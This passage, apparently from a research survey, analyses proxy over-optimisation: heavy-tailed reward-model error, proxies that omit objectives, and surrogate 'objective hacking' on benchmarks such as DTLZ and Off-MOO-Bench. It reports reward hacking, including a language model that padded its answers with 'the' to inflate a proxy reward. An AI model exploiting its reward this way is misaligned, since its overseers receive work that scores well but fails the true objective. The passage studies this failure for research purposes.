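The noise lowers the true value achieved, since selecting on the true value directly would have given 2.51 at n = 100. However, the true value never starts to fall as n increases. Even if the noise had nine times the variance of the true value, a tenth of the gain would still be real at every n.

The narrow exploit leaves 99.9% of the scores exactly right but still leads to total loss. Someone who tested the two proxies on a few hundred random solutions would almost certainly choose the wrong one for use under high optimisation pressure. A generated proxy's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves under optimisation.

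### Heavy-tailed error and catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved theorems about which kinds of added error a KL penalty can control. They write the proxy as the true value plus an error, and classify errors by how quickly the probability of extreme values shrinks. It shrinks at least as fast as some exponential for light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, and more slowly than any exponential for heavy-tailed errors.

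If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit. This is because the best policy's weight, e^(proxy/β), splits into e^(true value/β) × e^(error/β). Since the two parts are independent, the policy selects on the true value as strongly as it would with a perfect proxy. It also selects for large errors, which adds divergence without changing the expected true value.

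Heavy tails break this argument, because a policy can then buy any amount of proxy reward for almost no divergence. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. Errors above a threshold t then average 1.5t. Here are two ways to add about 15 to the expected proxy:

- Produce errors above 1,000 in 1% of answers. Their natural probability is one in a billion, and the KL divergence is about 0.15.
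- Produce errors above 1 million in one answer out of 100,000. Their natural probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003.

For normal error with variance 1, the same gain through the error alone would require a divergence of at least 112.5. In the heavy-tailed case, raising the threshold further keeps the gain, shrinks the divergence towards zero and leaves nearly all answers unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, where policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward but a true value no better than the starting policy's.

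The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under a fixed penalty, both the reward and the divergence grow, which may still allow real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a set target. Once the expected proxy is very large, a policy can raise it further by giving up some quality in exchange for more extreme errors.

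They also proved a version without KL, where any solution whose proxy value exceeds a threshold is accepted. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold brings the expected true value back to that of a random solution. The narrow exploit has a worse outcome, since the true value falls from 0.5 for a random solution to 0.

Their test of this result is the closest existing work to a generated testbed. They drew true values and independent errors from chosen distributions and applied best-of-n with n from 1 to 65,536, running 100 trials. The true value had twice the standard deviation of the error in all cases but one. With normal error, the true value of the selected sample kept rising as n increased. With lognormal or Student-t error, both heavy-tailed, it began to fall at n of around 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations of distributions.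 They place the sixth peak near 100,000, which is beyond the largest n they say they tested. With error from a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, selection never improved the true value.

In another experiment, they used a language model with about a billion parameters. An existing reward model served as the true objective, and the proxy added to it a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty during training to keep the divergence near 0.5. The proxy reward rose above 1 billion, and the model's answers filled up with "the". Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the rewards would have prevented this.

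Another remedy is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence. At order 2, this takes the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one and averages the ratios over the new policy before taking the logarithm, so a few huge ratios dominate the result. The second policy in the list above has a KL divergence of 0.0003 and a Rényi divergence of 18.4.

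To test the penalty, Zhang and colleagues made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their magnitude to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping the sign. They measured the results with a second, stronger reward model, whose scores rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty but typically rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. Raising the scores to a power this way doesn't change their order, so best-of-n would choose the same answers before and after. A testbed that makes its proxy heavy-tailed this way will therefore show no effect from the heavy tail if best-of-n is the optimiser.

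### Light-tailed error that depends on the true value

The error in the narrow exploit never exceeds 2, so its tail is as light as possible. It causes a collapse because it occurs only in worthless solutions. If the same bonus of 2 goes instead to a random 0.1% of solutions, regardless of their true value, the exploit rate is unchanged but the expected true value under best-of-n reaches 0.96 at n = 45, dips to 0.70 around n = 1,800, and recovers to 0.90 by n = 10,000. It recovers because larger batches contain several solutions with the bonus, and best-of-n selects the best of them. Under a KL penalty there is no dip, for the reason given in the previous section.

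The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed, so independent error should not have caused over-optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues had observed it. Kwa and colleagues concluded that error and true value are probably linked in real reward models, in that the answers with the largest errors have features that people dislike. They also allowed that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails.

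It is not enough for the error to average zero at every true value. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true value is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 where the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero everywhere else. Accepting only solutions whose proxy is at least 1 gives an average true value of 0.74. At a threshold of 3.5 the average falls to 0.31, because nearly all the accepted solutions have true values between −1 and 1 and large positive errors. As the threshold rises further, the average climbs again, reaching 0.50 at a threshold of 8, and tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. This is because, among solutions with errors, those with a true value near 1 need the smallest error to reach the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, because the true value cannot grow without limit.

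The most realistic form of dependence may be a difference in spread between right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse questions with a checkable answer, where the true value is simply whether the answer is correct. If both groups have normally distributed scores, best-of-n first improves and then deteriorates whenever the wrong answers have the lower mean and the larger standard deviation. At small n the means decide the winner, and at large n the spreads do. Equating the typical top score of each group gives a rough crossover at

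n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula puts the crossover at n = e², or about 7. Numerical calculation shows that best-of-n picks a correct answer about 65% of the time at n = 5, 45% at n = 100 and 20% at n = 1,000. If the standard deviation of the wrong answers is 1.25 instead, the crossover moves to about 3,000. An error of 0.25 in estimating one standard deviation can therefore change the predicted crossover by a factor of about 400.

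This model would be easy to add to a generated problem because the designer only has to make the noise larger for bad solutions than for good ones. It doesn't require heavy tails or a hidden well.

### Measuring the tails of actual reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the score distributions of two open reward models that are now old, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama text. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were also approximately normal.

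Since random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of answers would have produced a divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by about 0.02. They took these results as evidence of light tails, but cautioned that a stronger search might find something worse.

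Later work mostly agrees for ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues had to create heavy tails artificially because, they write, common open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, with 5,000 samples for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the scores was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. The sample is narrow, and the shape can differ between prompts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plotted 8,192 scores for each of four prompts, from a reward model that stood in for human judgement, and found that the scores need not be normally distributed.

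Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) report tails ranging from light to heavy across 500 prompts with 1,024 answers each. This doesn't conflict with Kwa and colleagues' result, because the two papers define heavy tails differently. *Best-of-Tails*, the 2026 paper, rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. In Kwa and colleagues' strict sense, no distribution with a maximum is heavy-tailed.

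Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimates the tails of toxicity scores, using an index that is 0 for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one. Adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but with 30,000 the difference was 0.009. The scores were probabilities, and analysing them directly gave indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. After a transformation that removed the limits at 0 and 1, the indices were close to 0 or slightly negative. Zhou did not test reward models, but notes that Kwa and colleagues never checked whether their estimates stayed stable as the tail cut-off changed.

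The tail of the scores depends on the policy that produces the answers as well as on the reward model that scores them. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to exploit flaws in a reward model under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier. Measurements on the starting policy can't rule out such a change during training.

They also cannot rule out a narrow exploit. If one answer in 100,000 were an exploit, a sample of 16,000 answers would have an 85% chance of containing none, and the tail would then show nothing unusual. In the uniform example, the true value would still start to fall at about n = 316 and drop to half its peak by about n = 69,000.

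## A proxy that leaves out some of the objectives

Every proxy in the previous section was the true objective with an error added. A proxy can also fail because it leaves out something people care about, even if it is exact about everything it covers. Problems with several objectives make this easy to study, because we can define the true objective as a combination of all of them and leave some out of the proxy.

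### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of attributes, each with a minimum value. True utility rises with every attribute, but the proxy rises with only some of them and does not depend on the rest. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an optimiser can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

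Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, and the optimiser shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first:

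| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The turning point comes when all four attributes equal 5. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true utility by 1.86. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and true utility ended below its starting value each time.

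The optimiser can reduce any omitted attribute that is above its minimum and use the freed resources to increase the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. These minimums may still be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives a condition for unlimited loss of true utility. For every utility level u, the set of states that the resources allow and whose true utility is at least u, ignoring the attributes' minimums, must be compact. Here, that means moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or takes true utility below u. If this condition holds and one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough, maximising any proxy of this kind eventually pushes true utility down to u or lower, however low u is.

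The recommendation example does not meet the theorem's requirements, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that it does. The theorem assumes that raising an attribute always uses more resources, but under the example's sum-of-squares constraint, lowering a negative attribute also uses more. Maximising the proxy therefore lowers diversity only to 0, and true utility ends at 14.14, even if diversity is allowed to go as low as −1,000. The example still has a turning point, but true utility could fall without limit only under a different constraint.

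### Neth's objections

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses a constraint that does fit. Two attributes, x and y, must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x. If y cannot go below 0, the proxy is highest at x = 4.25 and y = 0, where true utility is also 4.25. If y could go as low as −10, the proxy's maximum would rise by only 0.07, while true utility at that point would fall to −5.68.

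Neth's first objection is that the theorem describes what happens when the minimums are low enough, and they may not be. With a minimum of 0 and a start at (2, 2), true utility begins at 4 and ends at 4.25, so maximising the proxy beats doing nothing. True utility can still rise and then fall along the way. An optimiser that uses up the spare resources first will raise x to 4 and leave y at 2, which brings true utility to 6. It then gives up y for small gains in x, and true utility falls to 4.25. Comparing only the start and the end would show a slight improvement and miss this fall.

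The second objection is that the condition excludes every true utility with a worst possible value. For example, an S-shaped function can squeeze x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. The turning point stays where it was, but the condition no longer holds. A turning point can therefore occur without the condition, though this doesn't refute the theorem, which is about unlimited loss.

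Neth prefers two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. A fully optimised proxy then misses the best state.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. A fully optimised proxy then leaves things worse than before.

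In the example, the best state is x = y = 3.32, so Minimal Balance holds wherever the optimiser starts. Actual Balance holds if the optimiser starts at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but fails if it starts at (2, 2). Actual Balance is nearly circular, since the optimiser is already known to drive omitted attributes to their minimums. But it is easy to check in a generated problem, because a researcher can calculate every quantity in the condition. Neither condition determines when true utility starts to fall, which, as Neth notes, depends on the path the optimiser takes.

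Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest changing the proxy during optimisation. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the recommendation example, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity at the start, and 0.1 for all four attributes at the turning point. They prove that the process converges to the best state if the proxy always consists of the most and the least sensitive attributes and the others stay constant. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and the true utility, which would make a proxy largely unnecessary.

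### Leaving out one objective of DTLZ2

Two-objective DTLZ2 shows how much the result depends on the optimiser's path. Its costs are (1 + g) × cos θ and (1 + g) × sin θ, where the position parameter sets the angle θ between 0° and 90° and the distance parameters set g. In this example, the true cost is the larger of the two costs, and the proxy is the first cost alone. The lowest true cost is 0.71, at g = 0 and θ = 45°.

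The search starts at g = 1 and θ = 45°, where both costs are 1.41. If it reaches the front before changing θ, both costs fall to 0.71. It can then lower the proxy only by moving along the front towards 90°, where the proxy is 0 and the true cost has risen to 1. This is the usual pattern of over-optimisation, although the true cost still ends below its starting value of 1.41.

The order of these moves is an assumption. A search may move both ways at once, and the true cost then behaves quite differently:

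| How the search moves | True cost |
|---|---|
| Closes the distance, then moves along the front | Falls from 1.41 to 0.71, then rises to 1 |
| Does both at constant rates, finishing together | Rises from 1.41 to 1.46, then falls to 1 |
| Follows the proxy's steepest slope in tiny steps | Rises from 1.41 to 1.74 |
| Moves along the front first | Rises from 1.41 to 2 |

The proxy falls steadily to 0 in all four cases. In the last two, the search never fully closes the distance, because the first cost is 0 at 90° whatever the value of g. Once the search reaches 90°, reducing g no longer lowers the proxy. Best-of-n selection has the same problem. With uniform random draws, the average true cost is 1.65 for a single draw and approaches 1.80 as n grows.

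An experimenter who wants a dependable end point can narrow the range of the variables. *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* (Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Allmendinger, 2022) restricts each DTLZ2 variable to the middle half of its range, so that the front does not collapse to a single point when the optimiser ignores some of the objectives. In the two-objective example, θ then runs from 22.5° to 67.5°. The first cost can no longer reach 0, so reducing g always lowers it. Any search that fully minimises the proxy ends on the front at 67.5°, with a true cost of 0.92. The search's path still determines whether there is a turning point before that.

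### Simulated decision makers

Researchers in multi-objective optimisation have studied this kind of mismatch for years, but their aim is to help the person choosing among the solutions, called the decision maker, find the one they like best. Interactive algorithms alternate between searching and asking this person to compare or rank a few candidates. Testing these algorithms on people is slow, and it is hard to repeat a test often enough or to isolate one person's biases.

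*Machine Decision Makers as a Laboratory for Interactive EMO* (López-Ibáñez and Knowles, 2015) proposed replacing the human decision maker with a program. The program simulates a person judging solutions, whose preferences the optimiser does not know, and includes biases and inconsistencies taken from earlier models of human decisions. Later studies combined such programs with standard test problems. The test-problem generator supplies the objectives, and a utility function hidden from the optimiser supplies the true objective.

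Early simulations of a person's preferences used simple utility functions. *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms* (Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles, 2021) used a sigmoid (S-shaped) function based on behavioural economics. On problems with two and three objectives, two leading interactive algorithms did not consistently find the solutions the simulated person liked best, even though they had access to that person's answers. Regular feedback therefore does not guarantee a good result when preferences have a realistic shape.

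### Hidden objectives

The 2022 study by Shavarani and colleagues comes closest to the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. They call an objective hidden if the decision maker cares about it but the optimiser is not optimising it, and irrelevant if the decision maker does not care about it. Their example is a school-meal planning program that combines repetition in all the food groups into one penalty, although the person who approves the menus may mind repetition in one group much more than in the others. Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, credit Stewart with an earlier term for hidden objectives, "unmodeled criteria".

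The 2022 experiments covered 99 problems by the researchers' count, with four utility functions and 40 runs for each combination. Some of the problems were versions of DTLZ1, DTLZ2 and DTLZ7. The others were ρMNK problems, where the task is to find the best string of zeros and ones. In these, the researcher can adjust how correlated the objectives are and how rugged the landscape is. Each problem had 4, 10 or 20 objectives, and the simulated decision maker cared about only two of them. One of the utility functions was a weighted version of the "larger of the two costs" rule in the DTLZ2 example.

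The algorithm searched for 200 generations, then showed the decision maker five solutions to rank. It fitted a model to the rankings and used that model to choose between solutions that did not dominate each other. It did this up to six times per run. After each ranking, an added detection step measured how strongly every available objective correlated with the ranks, and the algorithm switched to the objectives with the strongest correlations. The researchers compared this version with one without detection and with an ideal version that had the true utility function and the right objectives from the start.

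When the number of objectives being optimised was fixed, the results of detection were mixed:

| Problem | Gain in the final solution's true utility |
|---|---|
| DTLZ1, 10 objectives | Almost as good as the ideal version, except under one utility function |
| DTLZ1, 4 or 20 objectives | Almost none |
| DTLZ2, 10 or 20 objectives | Improvement under two of the utility functions |
| DTLZ7 | Slight |
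| ρMNK | No significant gain |

In other runs, the algorithm started with all the objectives and dropped those that seemed irrelevant. With 10 and 20 objectives, this matched the ideal version on DTLZ1 and DTLZ2. On the ρMNK problems, it again did not significantly improve utility, but it saved a lot of computation. Across the experiments, dropping objectives cut the number of objective evaluations by up to 80%.

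The algorithm also tended to discard relevant objectives once it had optimised them, because all the candidates then had nearly the same value on those objectives and the correlation with the rankings disappeared. On ρMNK problems with 10 objectives, most runs found the right two after the first ranking, but by the sixth almost every objective was active again at least some of the time. This problem could affect any attempt to find missing objectives from people's ratings. If all of a language model's answers are equally polite, ratings of those answers cannot reveal that people care about politeness. In 2024, Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues added a safeguard against discarding relevant objectives, and also simulated decision makers whose preferences drift during the search.

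### Noisy and changing preferences

More recent studies make the simulated decision maker less consistent. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, sampled 50 simulated decision makers and tested three interactive algorithms on ZDT, DTLZ and WFG problems. One of the three was their own, which learns preferences as a decision tree. In some tests they added random noise to the decision makers' answers, and all three algorithms still performed fairly well.

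Their comparison with plain NSGA, which searches the whole front and asks no questions, is more revealing. These are the results for four objectives, where lower values are better:

| Algorithm | Average true cost of the final solutions | True cost of the best final solution |
|---|---|---|
| Quadt and colleagues' decision tree | 41% lower | 7% higher |
| PBO-R-NSGA-III | 48% lower | 76% higher |
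| DT-EMOA | 43% lower | 131% higher |

Each preference-learning algorithm concentrated on the region that its model of the preferences rated highest. This improved the typical solution, but a small error in the model was enough to exclude the best ones. Learning the preferences would therefore have helped a person who receives a random member of the final set, but someone who can inspect the whole set would have done better with plain NSGA. The comparison uses finished runs of different algorithms, so it does not show whether any of them got worse as it ran.

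In *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026) simulated a decision maker who switches between several sets of priorities. They used DTLZ2 with six objectives and WFG9 with eight, and each set of priorities put 80% of the weight on one group of objectives. Their algorithm learns the sets and how common each one is. In one comparison, it ended 0.282 short of the best possible utility, against 0.697 for a method that assumes a single set of priorities. When the simulated decision maker had only one set, a specialised single-set method did best.

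Anyone who reuses this testbed should check the utility function. As printed, it divides each of a solution's objective values (lower is better) by a weight and scores the solution by the smallest result. Any DTLZ2 solution with one objective value of 0 would then get a perfect score under every set of priorities, however bad its other values were. The usual function of this type uses the largest result instead.

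In *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures*, Yadav and Deb (2026) train neural networks to stand in for a human decision maker. The networks predict which objectives the person would want to improve, relax or leave alone, and by how much. The limits they learn to predict include some random variation, to imitate the imprecision of human answers.

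### What the studies measured

Most of the measures in these studies could not reveal a turning point. The main results of the 2022 study give the true utility of the final solution, which is one point on the curve. The researchers also plotted utility after each ranking, but only for the best solution found so far, which by definition never gets worse. Dubey and colleagues measure the gap between the best possible utility and the best found so far, which likewise cannot grow. Yadav and Deb count the questions asked, the solutions evaluated and how often the search reaches its target. Quadt and colleagues score the final set of solutions and add convergence plots for DTLZ1, DTLZ2 and DTLZ7.

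Tracking the best solution so far makes sense if the decision maker can identify it later. Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually can't, because even if they have saved every earlier version, they would have to measure the true objective to know which was best.

To look for over-optimisation, a researcher would fix the set of objectives being optimised, ask the decision maker nothing, and record the true utility of the proxy's top-ranked solution in each generation. Much of the software already exists. The code for a later version of the 2022 study, *Detecting Hidden and Irrelevant Objectives in Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization*, is public, and its simulated decision maker calculates the true utility.

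## Surrogates fitted to samples from standard test problems

In the previous two sections, the experimenter wrote the proxy by hand, either adding an error to the true objective or leaving part of it out. Real reward models get their errors from training, because developers fit them to a limited set of examples and they have to extrapolate to the rest. Optimisation researchers similarly fit a model, called a surrogate, to solutions they have already evaluated, then optimise it in place of the true objective. If the data come from a standard test problem, they can check the outcome against the true objective and the known front.

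### False optima and evolution control

Engineers use surrogates because a single true evaluation can take hours on a supercomputer. The danger is that the surrogate may have a best solution where the true objective has none. Suppose the true cost is x + 4/x for x between 0.5 and 8, which is lowest at x = 2, and a researcher has measured it at x = 4, 5 and 8. The parabola through these three points fits the data perfectly, but its lowest value in the range is at x = 0.5. A search that starts at x = 4 and follows the parabola downhill passes through these points:

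| x | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.90 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.59 | 8.50 |

The true cost improves until x = 2 and then gets worse, although nobody designed an error into the surrogate.

Yaochu Jin, Markus Olhofer and Bernhard Sendhoff warned of such false optima in 2002. According to Bhattacharya's *Evolutionary Approaches to Expensive Optimisation* (2013), Jin and colleagues found that evolutionary algorithms can converge on these optima. Their remedy, evolution control, uses the true function to evaluate either every solution in some generations or some of the solutions in each generation.

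A related method finds the surrogate's optimum, evaluates that solution on the true function and adds the result to the training data. In the example, the researcher would measure a cost of 8.5 at x = 0.5, where the parabola predicted 2.59. A cubic curve through all four points has its lowest value at x = 3.15, where the true cost is 4.42. With one extra measurement, the method moves from a solution much worse than the best original data point to one that is better.

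Bhattacharya notes that it is unclear how many solutions to re-evaluate, but thinks it logical to re-evaluate more often when the surrogate is less reliable. In RLHF, the equivalent of re-evaluation is to collect new human comparisons of the trained model's current answers and update the reward model with them.

### How Off-MOO-Bench works

This remedy is unavailable in offline optimisation, where the researcher has a fixed set of evaluated solutions and cannot evaluate new ones until the search is over. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews this field and describes its central danger as "objective hacking", the review's term for reward hacking in this setting. The optimiser exploits the surrogate's mistakes in regions without training data.

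*Offline Multi-Objective Optimization* (Xue, Tan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Off-MOO-Bench, a set of tasks for this setting. Sixteen of the tasks are synthetic, including all seven DTLZ problems and five of the ZDT problems. The others include engineering design, delivery routing and neural network design.

Each synthetic task has 60,000 evaluated solutions. To collect them, the researchers ran an evolutionary algorithm, mainly NSGA-II, and sometimes let inferior solutions survive to make the data more varied. They withheld the best-ranked solutions, usually the top 40%, from the training data, so the surrogate has no training examples from the region that the search is supposed to find.

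In the basic method, a neural network learns to predict the objective values by minimising its squared error on the training data. NSGA-II then runs for 50 generations, starting from the best solutions in the data and using only the network's predictions. The researchers then evaluate 256 solutions on the true objectives and calculate their hypervolume.

Xue and colleagues accept that the synthetic functions may not be realistic, but use them because their true fronts are known, researchers can choose the number of variables and objectives, and evaluation takes almost no compute. Kim and colleagues list the same advantages and two drawbacks. The functions are often smooth, whereas changing a single amino acid can abruptly alter a protein's properties. They also lack the rich patterns found in molecules or text, so they reveal little about the strengths of deep networks. Both drawbacks matter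 for reward models, which are deep networks that score text.

### Results on the synthetic tasks

Most methods improved on their data. The simplest good one fits a separate network to each objective, and it beat the best solutions in the training data on 14 of the 16 synthetic tasks, tied on one and lost on one. Here are the average ranks of several methods on these tasks, among 16 entries where 1 is best, together with their hypervolume on ZDT4, where higher is better:

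| Method | Average rank | Hypervolume on ZDT4 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 4.05 | 4.14 |
| Separate networks with IOM | 6.11 | 4.65 |
| One network for all objectives | 6.91 | 3.12 |
| Separate networks with RoMA | 8.95 | 3.18 |
| Gaussian processes (default version) | 9.09 | 4.60 |
| Separate networks with COMs | 9.81 | 4.56 |
| Best training data | 12.17 | 5.46 |

Other researchers designed IOM, RoMA and COMs to prevent objective hacking by changing how the network is trained. IOM makes the network represent known and newly optimised solutions similarly, and RoMA makes the network's predictions smoother. COMs (conservative objective models) search for solutions that the network may be overrating and train it to rate them lower.

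This caution did not help on most of the synthetic tasks. COMs did worse than plain separate networks on ZDT1, ZDT2 and DTLZ7, for example, where the plain networks extrapolated well enough to find good solutions far from the data. COMs did better on ZDT4, where the plain networks led the search to poor solutions. Some of the gap in the ranks may come from a difference in training data. Xue and colleagues trained the more advanced methods on only the better part of the data, and doing the same with the plain networks in a separate test slightly worsened their rank on synthetic tasks.

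ZDT4 is the most interesting task for over-optimisation, because every method ended with a lower hypervolume than the best training data. Each of its nine distance parameters has 21 local minima, and the networks probably failed to learn where the good ones were. The network-based searches began with the best solutions in the data, which had a hypervolume of about 5.46, and ended with hypervolumes between 3.12 and 4.65. NSGA-II keeps the solutions with the best predicted values, so those values should have improved, or at least not worsened much, over the same 50 generations. This combination fits the definition of over-optimisation. Without the true values for the intermediate generations, however, it is impossible to tell whether the search improved the solutions at first or made them worse from the start.

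Hypervolume can also hide such losses. On DTLZ3, the worst solutions in the data are so bad that the reference point is at about 1,700, 1,600 and 1,670 on the three objectives. The true front lies between 0 and 1. A solution with a value of 10 on every objective is far from the front, yet it dominates 98% of the volume between zero and the reference point. Several methods score 10.65 on this problem, but their solutions may still differ greatly in quality.

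### Predicted and true values

If a search exploits a surrogate's mistakes, the surrogate should be less accurate at the solutions it leads to than elsewhere. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Offline Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization*, published the figures needed to check this. They used two-objective versions of the DTLZ problems with ten variables and only 109 training samples each. One of their surrogates was a Gaussian process, a model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, with a standard setting that assumes a very smooth objective. These are its mean squared errors:

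| Problem | On general test points | At the optimised solutions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ1 | 4,670 | 10,100 | 2.2 |
| DTLZ2 and DTLZ5 | 0.028 | 0.059 | 2.1 |
| DTLZ3 | 26,900 | 25,300 | 0.9 |
| DTLZ4 | 0.039 | 0.270 | 6.9 |
| DTLZ6 | 0.011 | 1.52 | 143 |
| DTLZ7 | 0.049 | 0.129 | 2.6 |

DTLZ2 and DTLZ5 share a row because they are the same problem with two objectives, so the table covers six distinct problems. The error is higher at the optimised solutions on five of them. The pattern is weaker for a Gaussian process that assumes less smoothness. Its error rose on DTLZ1, DTLZ4, DTLZ6 and DTLZ7 but fell slightly on DTLZ2 and DTLZ3.

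The huge increase on DTLZ6 comes from search bias. The problem's distance term sums x^0.1 over the distance parameters, and a random x has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of making x^0.1 less than 0.5. Nearly all the training and test points therefore lie in a narrow band far from the front, where prediction is easy. The search then leaves that band, and the surrogate has to extrapolate. Judged only by its test error of 0.011, this surrogate would have ranked among the most accurate of the six.

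Squared error does not distinguish solutions that the surrogate overrates from those it underrates. For an engineering task, the design of a four-bar truss, Xue and colleagues plotted the predicted and true objective values of the solutions visited during the search and found that the network overestimated their quality. In one run the final set contained only two solutions. If the network wrongly rates a single solution as excellent, that solution appears to dominate all the others, and the search discards them. Training on only the better solutions largely fixed this for the truss, though some overestimation remained, and it did not consistently help on other tasks.

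Lyu and colleagues tried to keep the search away from uncertain predictions. Their method ranks solutions on both the predicted values and a pessimistic version of them. For a Gaussian process, the pessimistic version adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each predicted cost. One solution can dominate another only if it is at least as good on both sets of values. With the smoother Gaussian process and the default setting, the method reduced the error at the optimised solutions on 9 of 11 problems, but brought the solutions closer to the true front on only 5.

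DTLZ6 again shows the difference most clearly. At the most cautious setting, the surrogate's error fell from 1.52 to 0.37, while the average distance between the front and the nearest solutions rose from 4.40 to 5.29. The surrogate was more accurate at these solutions because the search had stayed closer to the data, where the solutions were worse. A reward model's accuracy on a trained language model's answers has the same limitation, since the reward model would also stay accurate if training had hardly changed the language model.

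### The offline-frontier shift

How far a search has to go beyond its data depends on how good the data are. *The Offline-Frontier Shift* (Holly, Silber and colleagues, 2026) measures this as a shift, the average squared distance from the objective values in the data to the nearest points on the true front. If half the solutions in the data lie on the front and the other half are 1 unit away, the shift is 0.5.

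They prove a lower bound on the shift of the solutions that a method produces:

s(output) ≥ s(data) − d(output, data)

Here d measures how different the two sets of objective values are. Each function in a chosen family is averaged over each set separately, and d is the largest difference between the two averages. The family must include the squared distance to the front. The result then follows because the average squared distance can differ between the two sets by at most d. For example, if the data have a shift of 0.46 and d is 0.1, the output has a shift of at least 0.36.

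The lemma implies that a method that reproduces the distribution of its data can, on average, get no closer to the front than the data. It does not imply that moving away from that distribution helps, since d is also large when the output is much worse than the data. In their experiments, Holly and colleagues estimate d with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure. They don't show that MMD's family includes the squared distance, so their measured values cannot be put directly into the inequality.

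The experiments compare two kinds of method on Off-MOO-Bench. One kind fits a surrogate and searches it with NSGA-II, as before. The other uses generative models, which learn to produce solutions like those in the data and are then steered towards better objective values. To increase the shift, the researchers ranked the data for the ZDT problems, removed the best 10,000 solutions and drew a training set of 10,000 from the rest. They repeated this step by step, removing another 10,000 each time. The table gives the average distance of the resulting solutions from the front, counting only the objectives on which they fall short:

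| Shift of the data | Surrogate and NSGA-II | Generative models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.461 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.486 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 0.513 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 0.545 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 0.585 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.632 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
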